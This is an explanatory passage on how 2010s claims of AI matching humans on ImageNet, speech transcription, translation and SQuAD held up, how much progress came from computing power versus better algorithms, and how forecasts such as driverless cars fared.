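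| Test | What counted | The people | People's result | Machine's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2015 | Top-5 error | One trained annotator | 5.1% | 4.94% |
| Phone calls between strangers, 2016 | Word error rate | Professional transcribers on routine work | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Phone calls between friends and family, 2016 | Word error rate | The same transcribers | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Chinese to English news, 2018 | Ratings of single sentences | Professional translators | No significant difference | No significant difference |
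| SQuAD reading questions, 2018 | Answers that match a reference word for word | Online workers | 82.3% | 82.7% |

### ImageNet in 2015

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by Kaiming He's team at Microsoft, claimed to surpass human performance on ImageNet. The human score came from Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet contest and had tested two trained annotators. Each chose five labels per picture from a list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example images for each category. The first annotator, Andrej Karpathy, practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 and had an error of 5.1%. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. In nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes, the annotator had not noticed that the right category was on the list.

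The network's lead over Karpathy amounts to two or three of his 1,500 images, which is well within the margin of error on his score, about 1.1 percentage points either way. The 4.94% also came from combining six networks, and the best single network had a 5.71% error rate on a separate set of images.

Choosing a different person for the comparison would have moved the date of parity by years. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal trial with five untrained people, whose median error was 19%. AlexNet beat that in 2012. The 2013 winner, with an error of 11.7%, narrowly beat the second annotator.

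Doing well on the test also took knowledge that few people have. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, and 37% of Karpathy's errors were confusions between similar animals or objects, compared with 7% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused about a fifth of its errors and none of Karpathy's. Kaiming He's team warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors with everyday objects.

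Allowing five guesses can also remove the need to make hard distinctions. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so once a system recognizes a turtle, it can name all five and be sure of a point. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues therefore allowed one guess and accepted any label that was correct for the picture. Five of the researchers trained for the test and took it. They scored 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the networks of early 2015, and only the newest networks of 2020 matched the best of the five.

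| | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Weakest person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Best network, 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 84.2% | 75.7% |

By this measure the 2015 claim came about five years early. The comparison may favour people somewhat, because the researchers who took the test had also decided which labels were correct. Three of them had also seen the test pictures before, though they waited six months before taking the test. Neither fact easily explains why the networks lost 5 to 8 points on new pictures while the people lost less than one. Shankar and colleagues also found that the best person got more than 99% of inanimate objects right, compared with 95% for the best network, so most of the networks' strength was in telling animals apart.

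### Conversational speech in 2016

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used two sets of recorded American phone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and family talk freely. To measure human performance, the Microsoft team added the recordings to the weekly workload of a transcription firm. One person typed out each clip and a second corrected the transcript, with no special instructions.

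The machine's lead on Switchboard, about 20 words in 21,400, was not statistically significant. The larger question was whether routine transcription fairly measures what people can do. At IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues repeated the measurement with three hand-picked transcribers, who listened to the recordings several times (*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017). A fourth then checked their work.

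| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |

IBM used the error rates of the best of the three transcribers, 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, as its human score. This makes people look better, just as reporting only the best training run makes a network look better. The choice affects the comparison on Switchboard, where both machines fall within the transcribers' range, but not on CallHome, where even the weakest transcriber, before any checking, made far fewer errors than either machine.

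Some of the CallHome gap may come from how much context the transcribers had. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, point out that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard isolated clips, as the machine did. That made Microsoft's comparison fairer to the machine but a less accurate measure of human ability.

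IBM's second objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo, who both worked on the Microsoft system, checked this. The machine's error rate was 5.9% for familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of them, had almost the same gap (6.0% and 7.7%), so the four were probably harder to understand. With so few new speakers, a small advantage from familiarity is still possible.

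Machines pulled clearly ahead of human transcribers on Switchboard within a few years. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and removed some quirks of the scoring. The error of IBM's latest research system fell from 4.6% to 2.3%, so about half of its apparent mistakes had come from the test. IBM had tuned the system on this test, so the 2.3% figure somewhat overstates its accuracy. The two best human transcription services tested scored 4.3% and 4.8%, at $2.75 and $1.25 a minute, while a commercial service from Microsoft scored 4.5% for about 3 cents a minute.

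### Chinese to English news in 2018

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators and clearly beaten non-professionals. Bilingual online workers had rated the translations one sentence at a time.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral and colleagues, quotes the two definitions of parity behind this claim. The first requires a bilingual person to judge the human and machine translations equally good. The second, which is the one a test can apply, requires only that their scores show no statistically significant difference. This is easier to achieve on a weak test, such as one with few judgments. If judges prefer the human translation 55 times in 100, the machine passes, because chance often produces such a split. The same machine translations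 would fail if judges preferred the human ones at the same rate over 10,000 comparisons.

Toral's team also found that part of the Chinese text had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and professional translators still did better than the machine on articles first written in Chinese. When the team compared types of judge, professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from the machine's.

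In the same year, Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators whether a machine or a human translation conveyed the meaning better. When judging single sentences, the translators chose the machine translation 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. When judging whole articles, they chose the machine translation 37% of the time and the human one 52%. A system that translates each sentence separately may give the same person or organisation two different names, an error that judges can't detect from a single sentence.

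The two groups collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), which attributed the parity result to weaknesses in the evaluation. Rating single sentences was normal practice at the time and had worked well enough while machine translations were obviously worse than human ones, but Microsoft's system had become good enough to need a stricter test.

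### Reading comprehension on SQuAD

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) has more than 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about passages from Wikipedia. Every answer is a stretch of text in the passage. Several workers marked the answer to each test question, and the human score measures how well one worker's answer matched the others'. Much of what counts as human error is therefore disagreement about where an answer starts and ends.

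Besides exact matches, the test uses the F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's words that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the system gave. If the reference is "in 1998" and the system answers "1998", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

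The best F1 score rose from 67 in August 2016 to 95 in May 2019, compared with 91.2 for people, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba had passed the human score for exact matches, and news reports said that machines could read better than people.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown six months earlier why that didn't follow. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), they added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. If a question asked which quarterback had played in one game, the added sentence might name a different quarterback in an invented game. The added sentence never contradicted the correct answer, but the average F1 score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%.

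People's scores fell too, from about 93% to 80%. Much of that fall came from the method, which tried several sentences per question and kept the worst result, so it also picked up people's ordinary slips. The systems' much larger fall suggests that many of them had been selecting the sentence that shared the most words with the question, which usually worked on the original test.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

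Training reinforces whatever lowers the loss, including reliance on patterns that happen to accompany the correct answer in one dataset. A test set from the same dataset usually contains the same patterns, so it can't show whether a network relies on them.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error. Backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each pixel as well as with each weight. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this for a simple attack:

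altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss),

where ε is a small number and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. Every pixel moves by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. If a unit takes in 150,528 pixel values, the size of AlexNet's input, with weights that average 0.01 in size, then shifting each value by 0.007 can change the unit's sum by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5.

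Goodfellow and his co-authors altered a photograph that a network had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence, and the network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look identical to people. The researchers also tested a network that misread fewer than 1% of ordinary MNIST digits. It misread 89.4% when the digits were altered much more strongly than the photograph, though they were still readable. Training on altered digits cut the error rate to 17.9%, but only for that kind of attack.

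Even without an attacker, a network may rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it or an elephant by its skin. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer was one of the two, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a 50-layer ResNet chose it 22% of the time. The same design chose the shape 81% of the time after training on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. The preference for texture had therefore come mostly from the training pictures, not from the design of the network.

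*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traced some of the patterns that networks exploit to how ImageNet's creators collected the dataset.

Annotation artefacts are clues that people accidentally leave in the test questions they write. For SNLI, a large language test, online workers read a picture caption and wrote one sentence that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. Systems then had to sort the sentences into these three categories. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. Workers had often used words such as "nobody" to make a sentence false, and had kept true sentences vague. On the questions this classifier got wrong, the leading systems scored about 14 or 15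 points lower than on the full test. They still did far better than chance, so they were using the captions as well.

### What the scores got right

These failures show that scores overstated the systems' abilities, but they don't show that the systems had none. Networks ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNet's original labels as on the corrected labels of Shankar and colleagues. The size of recent gains is less certain, since *Are we done with ImageNet?* found them substantially smaller on another set of corrected labels.

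Correcting a benchmark's labels sometimes raises a system's score. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined all 676 apparent mistakes a large network made on about 18,000 ImageNet pictures. In 298 cases, the network was right, the answer was unclear or the label was wrong. About 150 of the 378 real mistakes were obvious, which is fewer than one for every 100 pictures tested. Most of the real mistakes were confusions between similar things, and only 13.8% came from misleading cues such as the background.

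People also rely on shortcuts. Russakovsky and colleagues noted that a person can identify a quill from a few barely visible feathers near somebody's hand, and they counted this as a human strength. A network that inferred the quill from the hand would be using the same kind of cue. The important difference is that in the 2010s, people's cues usually worked much better in new conditions than networks' cues did.

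In speech recognition, the machine's mistakes resembled people's. Stolcke and Droppo showed conference attendees pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had made. The attendees were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, not significantly better than guessing. The machine and people also tended to make more errors on the same speakers.

Larger models and more varied data later fixed several of the failures. A 2018 version of SQuAD added more than 50,000 questions that looked answerable but were not, so that matching words would no longer be enough to answer correctly. The best F1 score on this version rose from 62 to 90 in 13 months. In 2023 a Google vision network with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, not far below the 96% for people.

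Sam Bowman, whose group built the GLUE language tests, told the AI Index in 2019 that researchers were solving difficult tests about as fast as they could invent them, but had not solved language understanding "in any satisfying way". He thought current methods had clear weaknesses that nobody yet knew how to measure fairly.

### Which weaknesses remain?

The best recent evidence on vision is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, in which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for published scores. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the pictures had more than one correct label. The ImageNet contest's organisers had found far fewer errors in their own check, but they had not redefined the categories or identified snakes by species.

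On the relabelled pictures, EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own categories, scored 91.4%, while GPT-5.4, a general model that handles both text and images, scored 77.6%. But where a picture showed one kind of object and its original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Some of EVA-02's lead on the full test may therefore come from having learned how ImageNet's pictures were labelled, including the mistakes.

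Models still depend on background, though less than they did. When Volkov and colleagues cut out each object and showed it alone, EVA-02's accuracy fell by 33.5 points and Gemma 4's, another general model, by 15.7. Many of these objects were tiny, so missing detail explains part of the fall. With larger cut-outs that kept most of the picture but only one labelled object, accuracy fell by 13.6 and 9.6 points respectively. General models now have little trouble with toys and drawings. GPT-5.4 lost 2.3 points on them, while EfficientNetV2, an older type of network, lost 9.8.

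Adversarial examples have proved harder to eliminate, though ten years of work had greatly reduced the problem on small pictures by 2024. That year Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified about 74% of CIFAR-10's tiny pictures under a standard attack, up from about 70% for the previous best. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at about 90%.

In speech, the remaining errors depend heavily on who is talking and where. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that five commercial systems got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested newer systems on 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents and found large gaps between accents, even for systems that did well on average. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026),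 error rates were 1.5 to 2 times as high for people speaking English as a second language, and background voices caused four to five times as much trouble as music.

People can still transcribe even clear broadcast speech better than automatic systems. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that an automatic system had a word error rate of 5.14% on American religious radio, while two human transcribers differed on 2.57% of words.

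Word error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most, because it counts a missing "uh" and a wrong digit in an account number as one error each. *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) instead measured whether 19 systems recovered structured items exactly. The system with the lowest word error rate ranked twelfth at recovering individual items, and even the best systems got at least one item wrong in 31% of the recorded segments.

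## How much of the progress was bought with more computing power?

Researchers in the 2010s had both better ideas and far more computing power to try them with. Larger networks, more data and the computing power to train them probably account for most of the decade's progress in language models and roughly half of the progress in image recognition. Both estimates are uncertain, and even the growth in computing power was hard to measure.

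### An estimate and its revision

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the training compute of the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Few papers stated their training compute, so OpenAI worked it out in two ways. One was to count the arithmetic. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much arithmetic as just labelling the image. With 1.2 million images and 90 passes, the total is

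1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

OpenAI's other method was to multiply the hardware's speed by the training time. Two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of their top speed give 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two methods don't always agree this well, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is just over 18 doublings in five years.

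OpenAI's trend rested on 15 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123, and several of them founded Epoch AI the same year. They found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Over *m* months, a quantity with a doubling time of *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d), so the two estimates soon diverge:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
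|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2012 to 2018) | 11.5 times | About 200,000 times |
| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, 2012 to 2022) | 4.3 times | About 1,500 times |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 5.7 times |

Moore's law is the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Both estimates imply much faster growth than that, but after five years they differ by a factor of about 140.

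### Why the two figures differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of period. Sevilla and colleagues used their own data to estimate a doubling time of 3.7 months for September 2012 to December 2017, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 6.2 months. So OpenAI's description of the early years was about right.

The trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used by the largest systems had not doubled since. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas at OpenAI's rate it would have used about 550 times as much.

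Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months up to the end of 2017 and 4.5 months afterwards, yet 5.7 months for the whole decade. The overall figure can be longer than both of the others because the first trend line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹.

AlphaGo Zero and a few other enormous systems explain much of that drop. From late 2015, starting with the original AlphaGo, some companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as was usual. Sevilla and colleagues treated these as a separate group:

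| Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 21.3 months |
| 2010 to 2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 months |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 months |

A single line fitted to both groups rises steeply when the very large systems first appear, even if neither group keeps growing at that rate. The computing power used by the ordinary systems doubled every 4.5 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, so its growth did not slow.

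AlphaGo Zero had a strong effect on the trend in OpenAI's series because it came at the end, where one extreme value can tilt the whole trend line. In a series that runs to 2022, it falls near the start of the large-scale period and makes later growth look slow. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems that set a record for compute, growth after 2015 was noticeably slower than before if they included AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, but about the same if they left them out.

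The researchers picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the division into two groups. But the 3.4-month figure was a poor guide to the years after 2017 whether or not the division is right.

The older data are less controversial. Training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law until about 2010, and the AI winters barely affected it. Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump at AlexNet. They estimate that compute started growing faster around 2010, when several groups were already training large networks on graphics cards.

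### Where the extra computing power came from

Moore's law would have increased compute only about sevenfold between 2012 and 2018. The remaining factor of more than 40,000 came from chips better suited to neural networks, more chips and longer training. OpenAI thought compute grew mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the large results of 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight graphics cards, and those of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. After that, larger batches of examples and specialised processors made it worthwhile to use many more chips.

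Part of the growth in computing power came from a rise in spending that could happen only once. A group training on two graphics cards spends so little that it can move to a thousand once its software can run on that many and a rich company agrees to pay. A bill of millions of dollars is harder to multiply by a thousand.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in computing power. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including trial runs. This figure was rough, because he assumed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of its public prices, at which the final training run alone would have cost $35 million. If computing power kept growing at the rate OpenAI had reported, then even allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and reach $200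 billion, about 1% of the US economy, in five or six years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, depending on who was paying and how fast hardware improved.

But spending kept rising after the jump. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Compute growth has therefore been less than half OpenAI's figure for the 2010s, and most of it has still come from larger budgets.

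Many people took OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, pointed out that it could equally be a sign that they would arrive later. If computing power had been growing faster than people realised, then each increase had produced less progress than they thought. He expected progress to slow down fairly soon unless something major changed, and he was wrong about that because companies kept paying for more computing power. But his point about the past still holds. Anyone who in 2017 credited the decade's results mainly to new ideas, without knowing how much more computing power had gone into them, was overrating the ideas.

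### The price of a lower error rate

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to measure how much performance depended on computing power. They reviewed 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. Most reported too little about computation to be useful, but image recognition had enough data for a detailed analysis.

On ImageNet, networks with half the error rate used about 500 times as much arithmetic to process an image, with a margin of error from about 130 to 15,000 times. When Thompson and colleagues instead measured the total capacity of the training hardware, half the error rate corresponded to about 16,000 times as much. Much of the increase came from running more machines for longer. A leading network of 2019 was trained on about 1,000 of Google's specialised processors for six days, while AlexNet used two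 graphics cards.

The amount of arithmetic per image explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet error rates, and publication date explained another 12%. By this estimate, three years of better algorithms lowered error rates as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. In the other areas with enough variation to analyse, differences in training hardware explained between 29% and 68% of the variation in scores.

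These percentages describe differences between networks, so they don't mean that computing power caused 43% of the progress. Groups with large budgets may also have had better engineers and newer methods, which would make computing power look more important than it was. The large amount of computing power needed for each improvement is harder to explain this way, since it appeared in every area with usable data. Thompson and colleagues thought this requirement would soon make progress along the same lines unaffordable. It has not done so yet, although costs have grown as they expected.

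### How much compute better algorithms saved

Researchers can also separate the effect of better ideas from that of more computing power by holding performance fixed and measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. They call the ratio of the old compute to the new the compute-equivalent gain, so a method that reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10.

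Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this to ImageNet. They trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, and counted the compute each one had used by the time its top-5 accuracy reached AlexNet's 79.1%. The saving has two parts, because a newer network may need fewer passes through the images or less arithmetic in each pass:

| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
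|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet, second version (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet, smallest version (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more arithmetic per pass than AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it took less total compute to reach the same accuracy. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with a 44th of the compute, while Moore's law had made computing about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

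The figure of 44 depends on some choices in the experiment. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its inventors had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate fall more smoothly during training for every network except AlexNet. This change often improved the later networks' results by a factor of two to four, so it may have favoured those networks, much as uneven tuning did in other comparisons of the period.

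Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought 44 was probably too low as a measure of progress in image recognition. It leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved, because nobody knows how much the methods of 2011 would have needed to reach the same accuracy, if they could have reached it at all.

Their results also allow a rough comparison between better algorithms and more computing power. Between 2012 and 2018, the computing power needed to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet fell 25-fold, while the amount used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Together, it was as if the largest runs had 7.5 million times the computing power of 2012, and better algorithms contributed about a fifth of the doublings in that increase. This estimate is speculative because it combines efficiency gains in image recognition with the growth of training runs that were mostly for other tasks.

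### The 22,000-fold estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made a similar estimate for language without retraining old systems. They collected published scores for 231 language models and started from a formula that predicts a model's loss:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants they fitted to the data. They then let N and D count for more each year, as if a newer model had more weights and text than it did. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two yearly improvements gives the yearly saving in compute.

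The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold, a figure that later papers often quote for 2012 to 2023. It is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues report that they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

They also estimated how much of the improvement between particular models came from scale, meaning more weights and more text, and how much from better algorithms. Because the factors interact, they averaged each one's effect over every possible order of adding them.

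| Comparison | Scale | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-2 (2019) | 87% | 13% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-2 (2019) | 75% | 25% |

Better algorithms mattered more in the first half of the decade, before companies began spending heavily on language models. This analysis also counts cleaner or better-chosen text as an algorithmic gain, so new network designs account for an even smaller share. An earlier study by two members of the team, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement in image recognition to algorithms.

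Most new designs for language models brought little or no improvement in the fair comparisons of the period. A 22,000-fold gain over nine years suggests a steady supply of good ideas, so it was not obvious where the gain could have come from.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing improvements by experiment. They changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as the non-linear function in each unit, the way the network marks word order, or the version of gradient descent. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplied together, and counting the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, they should have given a 21.7-fold gain. When the researchers combined them, the gain was only 7.9-fold, because their effects partly overlapped.

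Adding published estimates for changes the study had not tested, including better training text, brought the total to about 76, still 290 times too small to explain the figure of 22,000.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from one change whose value depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, with between 1.6 and 29 million weights. Subtracting the part of the loss that no model could remove, they found that the rest fell with compute, C, as follows:

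- **LSTM:** 39.7 × C^−0.067
- **Transformer:** 86.2 × C^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage widens as training runs get larger. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute each design needs shows that the gain grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend gives a ratio of about 77 for the larger training runs of 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023.

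A 2022 discovery about how to divide compute between more weights and more text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6, bringing the total for 2023 to about 3,360. Counted in doublings, the switch to the Transformer makes up 72% of that total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is only a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in either estimate.

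So most of the changes researchers made to language models helped little, as the re-tests had suggested, but the Transformer helped far more than it appeared to in 2017. Hernandez and Brown calculated that it needed 61 times less compute than the LSTMs of 2014 to translate equally well, but only 9 times less than Google's 2016 LSTM system, which already used attention. Observing a 352-fold gain would have required training an LSTM with about 10²² operations, several hundred times the compute used to train the original Transformer. Only a project on the scale of AlphaGo Zero had that much compute in 2017, and nobody had a reason to use it for such a comparison.

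Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) explains that if researchers keep comparing new models with an old design, a single invention can look like steady progress because budgets are growing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger Transformers improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with other Transformers. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress of the 2020s may therefore come from the Transformer's invention in 2017, and in that respect the late 2010s look better in retrospect than they did at the time.

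The size of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is uncertain, because the experiments were tiny by current standards and the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating their results by several powers of ten. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. In one 2017 comparison, careful tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. But an independent 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs as compute increased, which makes it less likely that poor tuning explains the whole difference.

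## Which predictions of the 2010s came true, and when?

In the 2010s, many people expected driverless cars and useful household robots too soon, while researchers expected AI to do advanced mathematics decades later than it did. Other forecasts, such as those for poker and school essays, were nearly right. Predictions recorded at the time are better evidence of how fast progress looked than later recollections, because the forecasters didn't know how things would turn out.

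### Driverless cars by about 2020

In 2016 Ford's chief executive promised that a car without a steering wheel or pedals would be carrying passengers in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reproduces a 2017 list of 20 such predictions by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he judges that none has come true.

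He doesn't count a car as driverless if people can help it remotely. By a looser standard, one small service did start on time, so the promises were wrong mainly about scale. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo has grown quickly since then. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). By April 2025 it was providing 250,000, and in March 2026 it announced 500,000 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that Waymo was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November 2026, but ridership had kept growing, at least in California. Data from the state's regulator show a record 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a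 week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

By November 2026, Waymo operated in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). In China, Baidu's robotaxis drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), less than half of what Waymo drives in a quarter.

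Half a million rides a week is a real business, but it is a small fraction of what people had promised. A million robotaxis each giving ten rides a day would provide 70 million a week, or 140 times as many.

The cars themselves seem to drive well. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures for 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 3.77. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the human rate is more than five times as high, so the figures could be off by a lot and the cars would still be safer.

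### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hospitals kept training radiologists. American programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had about 55% more radiologists that year than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

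That defence is partly fair. Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scans to take, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. But his advice was about training people, and a student who followed it would have given up a career in which demand was growing. He wrongly predicted the future of a whole occupation from a network's score on one task.

### The 32 milestones of 2016

The 2016 AI Impacts survey is a better test of whether the field as a whole was too optimistic than a few famous remarks, because researchers predicted when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks. Between 24 and 52 people answered each question, so the forecast for each task is rough.

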